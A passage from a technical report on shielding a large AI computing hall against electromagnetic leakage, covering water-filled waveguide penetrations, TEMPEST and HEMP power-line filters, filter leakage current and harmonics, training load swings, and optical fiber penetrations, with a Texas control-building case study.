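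Because the hall's air is sealed in, 1.5 MW of heat would warm it by about 7 K per minute if the coils stopped while the racks kept running, ignoring the heat that the racks and steel absorb. Opening a door would help very little and would break the shield. Pumps and coil fans therefore need backup power, and the racks need to shut down automatically when cooling fails.

Some air must still cross the shield, because people need fresh air and firefighters need to clear smoke. Replacing the hall's air every two hours takes 1.5 cubic meters per second, or 0.6 square meters of honeycomb each way at 2.5 m/s. Clearing smoke at six air changes per hour takes 18 cubic meters per second, or 3.5 square meters each way at 5.1 m/s. Local fire codes will set the actual figures, but on these assumptions the hall needs less than 10 square meters of vents in total.

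Smoke vents should not be soldered honeycomb, because smoke can easily exceed the 150 °C limit that ETS-Lindgren sets for the soldered joints during welding. USACE's guide describes arrays that a contractor welds from sheet metal or square tubes, and these should survive a fire better.

### What water does to a waveguide

Water has a relative permittivity of about 80, so filling a pipe with water lowers its cutoff frequency by a factor of √80, or about 8.9. The cutoff of a 10 cm pipe falls from 1.76 GHz to about 0.2 GHz.

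The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-188-125-1* notes, in its definition of a waveguide below cutoff, that the cutoff frequency depends on the material inside. Specifications and catalogs do not always correct for that material. USACE allows a 10 cm bore for piping in a 1 GHz shield but also requires a cutoff 1.5 times the highest frequency, which a 10 cm pipe full of water cannot meet. ETS-Lindgren's *Model Waveguide Feed-Throughs* (2026) lists pipe penetrations for water, gas or air but gives one cutoff for each size, calculated for air.

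| Pipe bore | Cutoff that ETS-Lindgren lists | Cutoff when full of water |
|---|---|---|
| 1.27 cm | 13.8 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| 2.54 cm | 6.9 GHz | 0.77 GHz |
| 5.08 cm | 3.5 GHz | 0.39 GHz |
| 10.16 cm | 1.7 GHz | 0.19 GHz |

Only the half-inch pipe in the catalog keeps USACE's margin for a 1 GHz shield when filled with water. The four-inch pipe's listed cutoff frequency is nine times too high for a water-filled pipe.

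Narrower tubes restore the cutoff. A bundle of tubes welded into a plate across the pipe works like a honeycomb vent for water. The next table gives the widest water-filled tube that keeps USACE's margin and how many tubes the reference hall would need in each direction at a flow speed of 2.5 m/s.

| Highest frequency to block | Widest tube | Tubes needed each way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz | 13 mm | 710 |
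| 2.6 GHz | 5 mm | 4,800 |
| 10 GHz | 1.3 mm | 71,000 |

The tubes can be short, since five diameters is only 65 mm even for the widest. The pressure loss, mostly from water entering and leaving the tubes, would be about 5,000 Pa for each crossing, and the pumps would need less than 2 kW to overcome it. The total bore area stays at about 0.1 square meters each way, though the metal between the tubes makes the plate larger. Dirt is a greater concern, because rust flakes and scale would soon block tubes 1.3 mm wide unless the water first went through a fine strainer.

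### Using the water as an absorber

Tubes that narrow may not be necessary, because water absorbs microwaves as well as lowering the waveguide's cutoff frequency. Calculated from standard values for pure water at 25 °C, the loss is about 39 dB per meter at 1 GHz, 260 dB at 2.6 GHz and more than 3,000 dB at 10 GHz. Water at 50 °C absorbs about half as much at 1 and 2.6 GHz.

Below 0.2 GHz, a plain 10 cm metal pipe, 5 m long and full of water at 50 °C, is a waveguide below cutoff and blocks almost everything. At 1 GHz the wave can travel through the pipe, but the water attenuates it by a little over 100 dB, and the loss rises steeply at higher frequencies. Shielding is weakest between these two frequencies, and at 0.3 GHz the pipe provides only about 13 dB.

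A bundle of 13 mm tubes covers that gap because it blocks everything up to 1 GHz, even when full of water. Together, the bundle and 5 m of metal pipe should provide at least 100 dB at all frequencies up to 10 GHz, with 710 tubes in each direction instead of 71,000. The bundle also protects the hall when staff drain the pipes for repairs. Empty 13 mm tubes have a cutoff of about 13 GHz, so they meet USACE's margin up to nearly 9 GHz.

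This calculation assumes pure water, but cooling systems usually contain corrosion inhibitors or antifreeze, which change both permittivity and absorption. ETS-Lindgren specifies its feed-throughs for nonconductive liquids, while treated water conducts slightly. Few public measurements are available to check the numbers against. Faust and Aloi (2018), in *Analysis, Modeling, and Measurement of Shielding Effectiveness for a Cylindrical Waveguide*, cite a 1984 report with limited data on fluid-filled tubes up to 7.5 GHz. They used air in their own measurements and left liquids to future work. Before relying on the design, an owner should have a sample penetration tested both empty and filled with the actual coolant at its working temperature.

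### Pipes, hoses and drains

A radio wave can enter the water only where the metal around it stops. If the building's water flows from the shield to the coolant distribution units in welded metal pipe, and through a metal heat exchanger inside each unit, signals in the hall cannot enter it, because the pipe acts as an extension of the shield. According to *MIL-HDBK-1195*, a pipe may not need an insert of narrow tubes if its joints are continuously welded, brazed or soldered, or tightly threaded, all the way to the equipment.

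In a real hall, such a circuit also contains valves, flow meters, pressure sensors and pump seals, and a rubber gasket or plastic window in any of them is an opening for radio waves. An owner could weld the pipes and still fit the bundles at the wall, so that one leaking flange would not undo the shielding.

Rubber hoses often connect a rack to its coolant supply. They don't weaken the shield if both ends are inside it, which is a good reason to put the distribution units in the hall, even though they take up floor space. If the units were outside, the rack's coolant would cross the shield after flowing through hose. USACE requires hoses and plastic pipes to change to metal before they reach the shield, but a wave that had already entered the coolant through a hose would continue into the metal section. Only a bundle, or several meters of water-filled metal pipe, would then stop it.

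The penetration must be metal, with a continuous weld or braze around it. *MIL-HDBK-1195* advises against clamped and threaded penetrations because oxidation spoils the contact, but standard plumbing often uses such fittings. The patent *Hydronic pipe penetration waveguide*, for example, describes a unit that brings chilled water into shielded enclosures and connects to ordinary grooved pipe couplings. These couplings make installation easier, but they usually seal with rubber. They are acceptable away from the wall if the unit's waveguide alone provides the attenuation and is welded to the shield.

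TEMPEST rules require a nonmetallic break just outside the wall, so the 5 m of absorbing metal pipe has to go inside the hall, where the run to the distribution units can provide that length. For the break, *MIL-HDBK-1195* suggests heavy-walled PVC, rated at about 20 atmospheres for a 5 cm pipe at 20 °C, or the plastic PVDF for hotter water, up to 149 °C. PVC softens as it warms, so PVDF is the safer choice for water returning at 50 °C. Fire rules may also require heat-resistant material around the plastic, because water would flood the area beside the shield if the pipe burned through.

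Drains and sprinkler pipes need separate treatment. They are often short and open-ended, so neither a long metal run nor a column of water protects them. A drain may be dry or full, and the designer has to assume whichever condition is worse. *MIL-HDBK-1195* calls for an insert in most drains, either honeycomb or a metal disk with a cluster of drilled holes. It also requires inserts in large sprinkler pipes, because their gasketed joints usually do not conduct.

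An insert in a floor drain catches debris, and a blocked drain is a greater risk in a liquid-cooled hall than in most rooms. One broken 10 cm pipe could release 20 liters per second onto a welded steel floor that holds water like a tray. Several drains with removable strainers above the inserts would be safer than one. NAVFAC now requires separate drawings for floor drains and cleanouts.

USACE also applies the waveguide rules to generator and boiler exhausts, but an AI hall with its generators outside the shield does not need those penetrations.

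### How far to trust the numbers

The formulas predict more attenuation for a perfectly made and mounted vent than anyone can measure. *MIL-HDBK-1195* gives one inch as a typical depth for honeycomb. At that depth, a 3.18 mm cell is eight diameters long and should provide about 255 dB at frequencies far below cutoff, but ETS-Lindgren lists 120 dB. Leakage around the frame probably accounts for part of the difference and the limits of test equipment for the rest, since even the laboratory analyzer that Faust and Aloi used had a range of only about 125 dB.

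The same experiment revealed a manufacturing error that calculations from the catalog dimensions would have missed. Faust and Aloi bought a 25 mm tube with a honeycomb insert and expected a cutoff between 30 and 32 GHz based on those dimensions, but they measured about 25 GHz. After checking their equipment, they measured the cells, which were uneven and averaged 7.5 mm across the corners instead of the 6.35 mm listed in the catalog.

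With air in the tube, the error in cell size hardly matters at 2.6 GHz. Water would lower the cutoff to about 2.8 GHz, very close to the frequency of the *Kraken* leak. By the attenuation formula, cells of the catalog size would weaken that signal by about 88 dB, but the cells the researchers received would weaken it by only about 50 dB. A difference of about one millimeter would reduce a water-cooled hall's shielding by 38 dB, so an inspector should measure the inserts before anyone welds them in.

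The effect of aging on shielding is even harder to calculate. The formulas assume unbroken metal around every tube, so they give the same result for a new vent as for one with a cracked solder joint or rust under its frame. Water can corrode a thin insert inside a pipe for years while the pipe looks sound from outside. *MIL-HDBK-1195* bars gaskets and clamped joints because of this kind of slow decay, but it doesn't give figures for how fast vents or pipes lose shielding.

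## Calculation: bringing in electric power and optical fiber

Air, water and glass fiber can cross a shield through narrow metal tubes, but electric power has to arrive on copper, so every power conductor needs a filter at the wall. The filters for the reference hall could require 40 steel cabinets, covering more than half of the perimeter. All the hall's optical fiber could come in through a plate about half a meter square.

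### How a power-line filter works

A power-line filter separates currents by frequency. US grid power alternates at 60 Hz, while the signals that a shield has to contain alternate thousands to billions of times a second. The filter combines two kinds of component whose impedance (opposition to alternating current) changes with frequency in opposite directions:

Z_L = 2πfL for an inductor, and Z_C = 1/(2πfC) for a capacitor

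Power flows to the racks through the inductor, a coil usually wound around a magnetic core. The capacitor connects the power conductor to the grounded shield. L and C are their inductance and capacitance. The table shows a 50-microhenry inductor and a 23-microfarad capacitor, plausible sizes for a small filter.

| Frequency | Inductor's impedance | Capacitor's impedance | Loss in one ideal pair |
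|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | 0.02 ohms | 115 ohms | 0 dB |
| 14 kHz | 4.4 ohms | 0.5 ohms | 18 dB |
| 1 MHz | 314 ohms | 0.007 ohms | 93 dB |

At 60 Hz, the inductor hardly resists the current and the capacitor diverts very little of it. At 1 MHz, the inductor blocks the signal and the capacitor gives it an easy path to the shield. The passband is the range of frequencies that the filter lets through, and the stopband is the range it blocks. Engineers measure the blocking as insertion loss, which is how many decibels weaker a signal becomes when the filter is inserted into a test circuit.

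One pair is not enough at 14 kHz, where secure rooms commonly need 100 dB, so manufacturers connect several in series. *Electrical Filters* (Parsons and Jephcott, 2017), a presentation from the British filter maker MPE, gives a rule of thumb that each component adds 20 dB of loss for every tenfold rise in frequency. By that rule, a five-component filter that reaches 100 dB at 14 kHz starts to block signals at about 1.4 kHz. A three-component filter would have to start at about 300 Hz, uncomfortably close to the frequency of the power itself.

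Ordinary capacitors filter poorly at high frequencies because their wire leads add inductance. Leads 20 mm long add roughly 20 nanohenries, so a one-microfarad capacitor starts to behave like an inductor above about 1 MHz. At 2.6 GHz, the frequency of the *Kraken* leak, its impedance would be over 300 ohms. Filters for secure rooms use feedthrough capacitors instead. The power conductor runs through the middle of the capacitor, and the outer electrode joins the metal wall all the way around, so there is no lead to the shield.

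Parsons and Jephcott call for that joint to have an impedance to ground far below one milliohm if a filter is to exceed 100 dB. In a standard 50-ohm test circuit, a single capacitor with one milliohm between it and the shield could provide at most 88 dB of attenuation, however large its capacitance.

The filter's cabinet keeps signals from going around the filter. NAVFAC requires a steel cabinet with two compartments separated by a metal barrier. Power enters one compartment, goes through the filter and comes out in the other, which keeps the filtered cables separate from the unfiltered ones. Gaskets seal the covers, with bolts no more than 75 mm apart. A cabinet can stand away from the shield if a welded steel conduit joins the two, because the conduit and the compartment holding the filtered cables then become part of the shield.

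The last component is the surge arrester, which conducts only when the voltage rises far above normal. Most are metal oxide varistors, ceramic disks that switch from insulator to conductor in nanoseconds. During a surge, the filter's first inductor holds back the current long enough for the arrester to start conducting and divert the surge to ground. Arresters have no effect on faint signals from computers, but an AI hall that doesn't need to survive a nuclear pulse still needs them to protect against lightning and switching surges, although smaller ones may be enough.

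### Why a HEMP filter may not stop eavesdropping

Manufacturers sell filters for both HEMP and TEMPEST, often in similar cabinets, but a filter can pass the HEMP tests and still let a computer's signals out. Under the HEMP standard, MIL-STD-188-125, technicians test filters with pulses. In the harshest short-pulse test, they inject 2,500 amperes with a rise time of 20 nanoseconds, and no more than 10 amperes may come out, a 250-fold reduction, or 48 dB. Antoni Jan Nalborczyk, MPE's technical director, writes in Interference Technology that the standard sets no insertion loss requirement for filters. MPE designed its basic HEMP filter to match the standard's requirement for the shield, which is 20 dB at 10 kHz and 80 dB from 10 MHz to 1 GHz. The filter let through less than 1.5 amperes of the pulse, but at 10 kHz it would weaken a computer's signal only about tenfold.

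ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Commercial and Defense Non-Tempest Powerline Filters* (2026) lists the insertion loss of the company's HEMP-only filters as 80 dB from 10 MHz to 1 GHz and 100 dB from 1 to 20 GHz, with no figure below 10 MHz. Its *EMP Commercial and Defense Tempest Powerline Filters* (2023) describes a TEMPEST line that provides 100 dB from 14 kHz to 40 GHz and also meets the standard's short- and intermediate-pulse tests. Filtering low frequencies requires larger coils and capacitors. A TEMPEST cabinet for four 1,250-ampere conductors is 2.54 m wide, while a HEMP cabinet for four 1,200-ampere conductors is 1.35 m wide.

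Low frequencies matter more on cables than through air. Copper carries kilohertz signals over long distances, and server power supplies generate them by switching tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second. A filter that works only above 10 MHz does not block them.

Heavy current can also weaken a filter, because too much current saturates an inductor's magnetic core and the coil then loses most of its inductance. NAVFAC distinguishes two series of power filter, W and X. Makers test W filters under load only from 100 kHz to 20 MHz. X filters also meet their stated performance at full current below 100 kHz, and usually weigh two to three times as much as W filters. An AI hall runs near full load for months at a time, so its owner should specify the X series.

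The test direction also differs. An older edition of the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications has testers send the signal from load to source for TEMPEST and from source to load for HEMP. The results would be the same if the impedances on both sides were equal, but a row of servers and a utility transformer have very different impedances.

A buyer also has to check the top frequency. USACE's 2007 volume of the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications recommended 100 dB from 14 kHz to 10 GHz for secure communications sites. The 2026 guide's default for power filters stops at 1 GHz, as does its default for the shield. Catalogs list TEMPEST filters rated to 40 GHz, so asking for the higher limit should not be difficult.

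### Twelve thousand amperes at 480 volts

The current in each conductor of a three-phase supply is

I = P / (√3 V)

where P is the power and V the voltage between phases, if current and voltage are in step. At 480 volts, a common supply voltage in large US buildings, the reference hall's 10 MW needs about 12,000 amperes per phase. At 13,800 volts, a common voltage for local distribution, it needs about 420.

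The largest cabinet in ETS-Lindgren's *EMP/HEMP Power Line Filters* (2026) has four filters of 1,250 amperes each, one for each phase and one for the neutral. Other product lines go up to 1,200 amperes. With either, the reference hall needs many cabinets to carry its current.

Even more filters are needed if the design follows NAVFAC's advice to use them at only half their rating when they feed loads, such as computers, that have substantial harmonics (currents at multiples of the grid frequency). Data centers also commonly have two independent feeds, either of which can run all the racks if the other fails.

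| Arrangement | Cabinets at 1,200 A | Cabinets at 1,250 A |
|---|---|---|
| Full rating, one feed | 11 | 10 |
| Full rating, two feeds | 22 | 20 |
| Half rating, one feed | 21 | 20 |
| Half rating, two feeds | 42 | 40 |

Forty of the 1,250-ampere cabinets, each just over 3 m high, would weigh 36 tonnes in total. Side by side, they would take up 102 m of the hall's 180 m perimeter. The doors, pipes and vents would have to fit into the remaining wall, unless the cabinets go into a separate room joined to the hall by welded conduits.

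Twenty cabinets on two feeds may be a sensible compromise. Each filter carries about 48 percent of its rating while both feeds work, and approaches its full rating only when one fails. Modern server power supplies are designed to keep harmonics low, so an owner who measures them may find that the filters don't need to be limited to half their rating even when one feed fails. Until the harmonics are measured, NAVFAC's rule is the safer assumption.

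ETS-Lindgren says that a site needing more than 1,200 amperes can wire filters in parallel. The current then divides according to the resistance of each path, so a filter with a slightly better connection carries more current and runs hotter than the others. NAVFAC requires parallel filters to share the current within 5 percent of the average. If one of ten fully loaded filters disconnected, the other nine would each carry about 1,340 amperes, 7 percent above their rating.

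The hall can avoid this problem because its load is split among many racks. With 20 cabinets on a feed, each cabinet could supply its own five 100 kW racks, which would together draw about 600 amperes. The cabinets would not have to share current, and a failure in one would affect only its five racks, which can switch to the other feed.

The filters also have to withstand the current from a short circuit until a breaker opens. A 2.5 MVA transformer (about 2.5 MW) with a typical impedance of 6 percent can deliver about 50,000 amperes into a fault at 480 volts. That is more than NAVFAC's minimum rating of 42,000 amperes for a 1,200-ampere filter, but well below the 200,000 amperes that ETS-Lindgren lists for its largest cabinets. Five such transformers outside the shield could feed the hall. A single transformer large enough to replace them could produce a fault current above 200,000 amperes.

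### Medium voltage with transformers inside

Bringing power in at a higher voltage and putting the transformers inside the shield would greatly reduce the number of filters. At 13,800 volts, a single set of three filters rated at 840 amperes could supply the entire hall while running at half their rating, and a second set would serve the other feed.

Filters for 480 volts are catalog products, but higher-voltage filters are harder to buy because there are fewer choices. *EMI Filter Capabilities* (2020), from the US maker EMS Development Corporation, lists filters for up to 6,600 volts AC and up to 5,000 amperes, with 100 dB of attenuation from 10 kHz to 40 GHz. The company doesn't say whether one filter can reach both maximums. A 13,800-volt supply exceeds the voltage limit even if the limit applies between each phase and ground, where the supply's voltage is about 8,000 volts.

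| Product range | Highest voltage | Highest current per conductor | Stated insertion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS-Lindgren, TEMPEST | 480 V AC | 1,250 A | 100 dB, 14 kHz to 40 GHz |
| ETS-Lindgren, HEMP only | 480 V AC | 1,200 A | 80 dB, 10 MHz to 1 GHz; 100 dB, 1 to 20 GHz |
| EMS Development Corporation | 6,600 V AC | 5,000 A | 100 dB, 10 kHz to 40 GHz |

The safety record is another concern. The patent application *Electromagnetic Pulse/High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP/HEMP) Filter System* (2019) says that earlier HEMP filters for 600 to 69,000 volts were unreliable and in many cases exploded. It gives no numbers, and its inventors had reason to stress the failures because they were promoting a replacement without oil-filled parts. They describe versions for up to 6,900 volts and for 15,000 to 23,000 volts, but a patent application doesn't prove that anyone has built them. The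 design is also meant for the HEMP standard, with 80 dB of shielding around its end compartments, so it might not satisfy a TEMPEST specification. MPE's own HEMP filters seem to have a much better record. CIE's *Ground-breaking MIL-STD single-line 1200A HEMP filters from MPE avoid overheating* says that more than 5,000 filtered lines have been installed without a reported electrical failure, although that is the maker's count.

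An intermediate voltage is more realistic. The hall needs 875 amperes per phase at 6,600 volts, or about 1,390 at 4,160 volts, a common US voltage. Both are within EMS Development's range, even at half rating. A site supplied at 13,800 volts would need one set of transformers outside the shield and another inside. If each stage lost 1 percent of the power, the inner one would add 100 kW of heat to the hall.

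Higher voltage also makes the filter easier to design because it allows more inductance. The filter's inductors cause a voltage drop, which NAVFAC limits to 2 percent with a purely resistive load. A simple calculation that ignores the capacitors gives a maximum total inductance of about 117 microhenries for a 1,250-ampere filter at 480 volts, and about 2,300 microhenries for an 875-ampere filter at 6,600 volts. With about 20 times the inductance, the filter can reach the same insertion loss with much smaller capacitors.

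Transformers inside the hall take up floor space that racks could use. Five 2.5 MVA units with their switchgear might need 25 square meters each, or about 7 percent of the floor in total. They should be dry-type or filled with a fluid that does not burn easily, because a fire in a closed steel box is hard to fight. Removing a failed transformer, which weighs several tonnes, would require a large door or a hole cut in the shield.

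For a hall built soon, 480 volts is the better-supported choice. It takes up a lot of wall space and needs many cabinets, but the filters already exist and each failure has a small effect. Medium voltage becomes attractive if a manufacturer can demonstrate a TEMPEST filter running at the required voltage and current for a long time.

### Current that flows to ground

The capacitors that divert unwanted signals to the shield also pass some of the 60 Hz current, even when the racks are not running. Parsons and Jephcott give the example of a 32-ampere TEMPEST filter that leaks 1.8 amperes to ground at 250 volts and 50 Hz. A residual-current breaker cuts the power when current escapes to ground, and one that protects people from shocks typically trips at 0.03 amperes, a sixtieth of what this filter leaks. MPE also makes low-leakage filters, which connect most of their capacitors between phase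 and neutral, but even these do not work with such breakers.

Across the hall, the leakage becomes a large electrical load. ETS-Lindgren puts it below 10 percent of rated current at 250 volts and 50 Hz. For a 1,250-ampere filter on a 480-volt, 60 Hz supply, that is up to 166 amperes per conductor. Forty cabinets could draw about 6,600 amperes per phase, more than half the current the computers draw. At NAVFAC's limit of 30 percent of rated current, the cabinets would draw 15,000 amperes per phase.

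This capacitor current uses almost no energy because it flows back to the supply in every cycle, but the cables and transformers still have to carry it. This reactive power could reach 5.5 megavars here. If backup generators start while the racks are off, their load is almost entirely capacitive, and their regulators may be unable to keep the voltage down. An owner can connect the filters in stages or add coils that cancel the capacitor current, such as the power factor correction coils EMS Development offers.

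Each spare filter an owner buys for safety makes this worse, because its capacitors draw current even when the filter carries no load. This is another reason to consider 20 cabinets instead of 40.

Ground-fault protection for a large supply works with much higher currents than a household breaker. It adds up the currents in all the conductors and trips if the sum is far from zero. In a balanced three-phase system, the capacitor currents of the three phases largely cancel. If the capacitors on one phase were 5 percent larger than the others, each cabinet could leak about 8 amperes of uncancelled current. A protective relay upstream of 20 cabinets must not trip on their combined imbalance but must still trip on a real fault.

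Sensors on the rack side of the filters do not measure the capacitor current, so they can be more sensitive. Placing transformers inside the shield also helps, because current from a fault between a rack and ground then returns to the neutral of the nearest transformer without passing through the filters.

A sound ground connection is essential because the leakage current could raise the metal case to a dangerous voltage if the connection broke. The filters' capacitors also stay charged after the power goes off. ETS-Lindgren's filters have internal resistors that discharge them in under 30 seconds, but NAVFAC still requires a label telling electricians to ground the terminals before working on them.

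### Heat and harmonics

If the whole 2 percent voltage drop came from resistance, fully loaded filters would turn up to 200 kW of the hall's 10 MW into heat. Real losses should be lower because part of the drop comes from inductance. Heating rises with the square of the current, so spreading the same load over twice as many filters halves the total heat. However, each added filter makes the capacitor problem worse.

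Cabinets outside the shield keep this heat out of the hall but still need cooling. NAVFAC wants a filter to stay below 85 °C when the surrounding air is at 65 °C. ETS-Lindgren lists a temperature rise of up to 25 °C at full load, which could bring the filter to 90 °C at that air temperature. A filter room at 40 °C would leave plenty of margin and probably extend the capacitors' life.

Harmonics especially endanger the capacitors. Power supplies that draw current in pulses produce currents at 300 Hz, 420 Hz and higher multiples of 60 Hz. A capacitor's impedance falls as frequency rises, so these currents flow through it readily and heat it.

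The capacitors can also resonate with the supply transformers. If one feed has 12.5 MVA of transformers with 6 percent impedance and 20 cabinets at ETS-Lindgren's leakage limit, the resonance falls at about 520 Hz, between two common harmonics at 420 and 660 Hz. With half the leakage, it would rise to about 740 Hz, close to another harmonic at 780 Hz. The designer has to repeat this calculation with the filters' measured capacitance, and again for the backup generators.

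NAVFAC's other remedy is a shielded isolation transformer, which has a grounded metal screen between its windings. Installed between the filters and the racks, it can keep some harmonics away from the capacitors. Transformers inside a medium-voltage hall could do this at no extra cost if the owner orders them with the screen.

### Fast load swings

During AI training, the power draw of the entire hall can fall and rise again within seconds or less, a problem that a command post would rarely have. This happens because thousands of chips work in step on one calculation, computing and then waiting while they exchange results.

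Suppose the hall's load swings between 10 MW and 4 MW while 40 cabinets draw 5.5 megavars. The power factor, the share of the power flow that does useful work, then swings between about 0.87 and 0.59, and the supply must keep its voltage steady throughout. The owner must also size the filters for the peak current rather than the average. Otherwise the inductors could saturate at each peak, and the filters would be weakest when the chips draw the most power. The 2019 patent application specifies a useful margin, with no saturation below 130 percent of rated current.

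Energy storage inside the shield can smooth the fast swings. If the load alternates between one second at 10 MW and one second at 4 MW, keeping the supply at a constant 7 MW takes 3 megajoules of storage. That is about 8 watt-hours for each of 100 racks, less than a phone battery holds. Slower changes need much more storage. Hiding a 3 MW change for an hour takes 3 megawatt-hours, a large battery installation that few owners would want inside a sealed hall.

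### What the filter cannot block

A power filter has to pass 60 Hz, so it also passes slow changes in the current that the racks draw. When the hall becomes busier or quieter, the current on the supply side of the filter changes too. A filter's 100 dB rating does not apply below 14 kHz, and far below that frequency the filter blocks almost nothing.

MIRI, a US research institute concerned with AI risk, identified the same limit while studying how inspectors could verify an international agreement on AI. Its paper *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes that commercial TEMPEST filters typically leave a passband in the kilohertz range. Moving the cutoff closer to the grid frequency would waste power.

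Increasing the filter's stopband attenuation does not help here. The owner can smooth the load inside the shield, schedule the work to keep the load nearly constant, or extend the guarded area to include the transformers and meters. Each measure reduces what an outsider could learn, but a hall connected to the grid will always reveal something about its power use.

### 800-volt direct current

The AI industry is moving toward supplying racks with direct current at 800 volts. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced in 2025 that it planned to make the change starting in 2027. The higher voltage saves copper compared with the roughly 50-volt busbars in many of today's racks, but it does not reduce the current through the shield. Delivering 10 MW at 800 volts DC takes 12,500 amperes, slightly more than at 480 volts AC.

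The hall needs DC filters only if the rectifiers that turn AC into DC are outside the shield. If they are inside, AC still crosses the wall and the filter count doesn't change. An announcement in Interference Technology describes an MPE range of filters for up to 1,500 volts and 2,400 amperes. Without derating, six of these filters could carry the current on each of the two conductors, or 12 in total for one feed. The announcement gives no insertion loss, so a buyer would have to check whether the filters meet TEMPEST requirements.

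With direct current, the filter's capacitors block the steady voltage, so no large current flows continuously to ground and the filtered circuit has no reactive power. A DC filter also doesn't have to pass a 60 Hz wave, so its cutoff could be lower, which would narrow the band of low-frequency signals that escape.

However, direct current constantly magnetizes the inductors' cores in one direction, so the cores must be larger or have gaps to avoid saturation. Large inductors also resist sudden changes in current, so the voltage at the racks would sag when the training load jumped unless there was energy storage on the rack side of the filter. Parsons and Jephcott warn that the resistors that discharge a filter's capacitors can interfere with equipment that monitors DC leakage.

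Until 800-volt halls are common, it is probably safest to bring AC through the shield and convert it inside. The owner could then replace the rectifiers at the same time as the racks, without changing the filters or the shield.

### Bringing optical fiber through the wall

Optical fiber is far easier to bring in than electric power because a fiber cable with no metal in it can pass through a waveguide below cutoff without a filter. NAVFAC forbids metallic strength members and shields inside the waveguide. That rules out steel wires that take the pulling force, metal armor against rodents and the copper wire that helps crews find buried cables. An outdoor cable with any of these has to end in a box outside the hall, where a technician splices its fibers to an all-dielectric cable made only of glass, plastic and nonconducting yarn.

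Glass and plastic lower the tube's cutoff frequency, as water does in a pipe, but much less. For example, a 24-fiber cable 5 mm across could run through a tube with a 5.5 mm bore. With only air in it, the tube has a cutoff of 32 GHz. If glass with a relative permittivity of about 4 filled the entire bore, the cutoff would fall to 16 GHz. With a real cable, the cutoff would be between the two, so 16 GHz is the cautious figure. It still meets USACE's margin for a shield that works up to 10 GHz.

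At 10 GHz, the glass-filled tube would provide about 25 dB of attenuation per diameter of length, so a tube five diameters (28 mm) long would provide about 125 dB. A 50 mm tube is no harder to install and would in theory exceed 220 dB. The welded joint between the tube and the shield would then limit the attenuation.

Common multi-fiber connectors are more than 10 mm wide and will not fit through the narrow bore, so installers must pull the cable through first and then attach or splice the connectors. Wider tubes would accept finished cables but lose protection at the highest frequencies. A 15 mm bore full of glass would have a cutoff of about 5.9 GHz and keep USACE's margin only up to 3.9 GHz, though it would still stop the *Kraken* leak.

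The tube blocks radio waves but not the light in the fiber, so the network equipment has to control what data leaves the hall.

### How many fibers cross

The number of fibers depends mostly on whether the training cluster fits inside one shield. For a pod of eight Nvidia racks that can work alone, MIRI estimates that a handful of links to the outside, each carrying 200 or 400 gigabits per second, is enough. The pod needs hundreds of fast links if it has to train together with others outside the shield.

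The reference hall's 100 racks make 12.5 such pods. The table uses five for "a handful" and 500 for "hundreds". A link may use two fibers, one in each direction, or eight fibers in parallel.

| | Links | Fibers at 2 per link | Fibers at 8 per link | 24-fiber cables at 8 per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster fits in one hall | 63 | 126 | 504 | 21 |
| Cluster spans several halls | 6,250 | 12,500 | 50,000 | 2,084 |

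These figures are rough, especially for the larger cluster. MIRI's low estimate is for pods that serve users with a finished model. A single hall that trains a model would also have to bring in training data and perhaps send out backups. A designer can get below the high estimate by keeping most network switches inside each hall and accepting slower connections between halls.

Even 2,084 tubes would fit in a plate of about 0.3 square meters if their centers were 12 mm apart. With so many tubes, the work of installing and managing the links is a bigger difficulty than radio leakage. A contractor has to make and inspect every tube, installers have to fit connectors to 50,000 fibers on site, and someone has to record where each fiber goes. More links also give the owner more traffic to monitor. Putting the whole cluster inside one shield simplifies all of this, which is a reason to build one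 large hall rather than several small ones.

### Control, alarm and fire-protection lines

Besides its power cables, a computer hall has many small wires for door locks, cameras, leak sensors, cooling controls, telephones and fire alarms. Each wire that crosses the shield as copper also needs a filter. NAVFAC requires telephone and signal filters in small shielded rooms to provide 100 dB of attenuation from 14 kHz to 10 GHz, and the 2026 guide for large shields repeats the requirement.

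Filters suit only slow signals, because a filter that passes the data on a line also passes any other signal in the same band. EMS Development sells filters for lines of up to 100 megabits per second, but such filters must have a passband of tens of megahertz. Telephone filters need closely matched components to avoid echoes, and Parsons and Jephcott put the tolerance at under 0.1 percent.

The better solution is to convert these signals to light before they reach the wall. NAVFAC recommends this for voice and data, and its reasons apply most strongly to fire alarms. Many alarm circuits check themselves for current leaking to ground, and the capacitors in a filter make them report false faults. An AI hall can have its own alarm panel inside the shield, with a battery and a fiber link to the building's main panel. The same approach works for the cooling controls, which should keep running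 if the link fails.

Firefighters' radios will not work through a good shield. The hall may need antennas inside, linked by fiber to a radio outside, and the local fire authority must approve them. The outside transmitter should stay off except during emergencies and tests, so that the system does not leak signals from the hall.

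## Built facilities: what has been shielded at megawatt scale

The closest public match to the reference hall is a utility's two-story control building in Texas, with about 84,000 square feet (7,800 square meters) of floor and filters where a 6.5 MW power supply crosses the shield. The main account is *Case Study Public Utility*, a marketing document from ETS-Lindgren, which made the shield. The utility's directors were worried about a nuclear electromagnetic pulse and about portable devices that damage electronics with bursts of radio energy, but the document does not mention eavesdropping.

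### Inside the Texas building

ETS-Lindgren built the walls from modular steel-skinned panels and the floor from welded steel plate, two methods that the military guides treat as alternatives. Combining them is sensible because maintenance staff can retighten the fasteners in a wall but can rarely get under a floor. Welders attached stainless steel drain waveguides to the floor plates before construction made the pipes below inaccessible.

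Waveguide vents let in fresh air and serve radiators, and high-temperature waveguides carry exhaust from 2.5 MW engine generators. The generators therefore seem to be inside the shield, which would follow the Army's advice to protect everything a site needs after a pulse.

If the radiators belong to the generators, they are a real example of air carrying a lot of heat out through a shield. If each radiator removes half as much heat as its generator makes in electricity, a plausible share for a large engine, it removes 1.25 MW. With the air warming by 25 K, this takes about 41 cubic meters of air per second, or 17 square meters of vent each for intake and exhaust at 2.5 m/s. But backup generators seldom run, so their vents collect much less dust than vents that cool computers all year.

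The main supply and every security, fire-protection and communication line have filters. ETS-Lindgren also supplied filters for power loads outside the protected volume, so some of the 6.5 MW may pass back out of the shield. That figure is the capacity of the supply, not a measured load. Optical fiber has its own penetrations.

### Counting the parts

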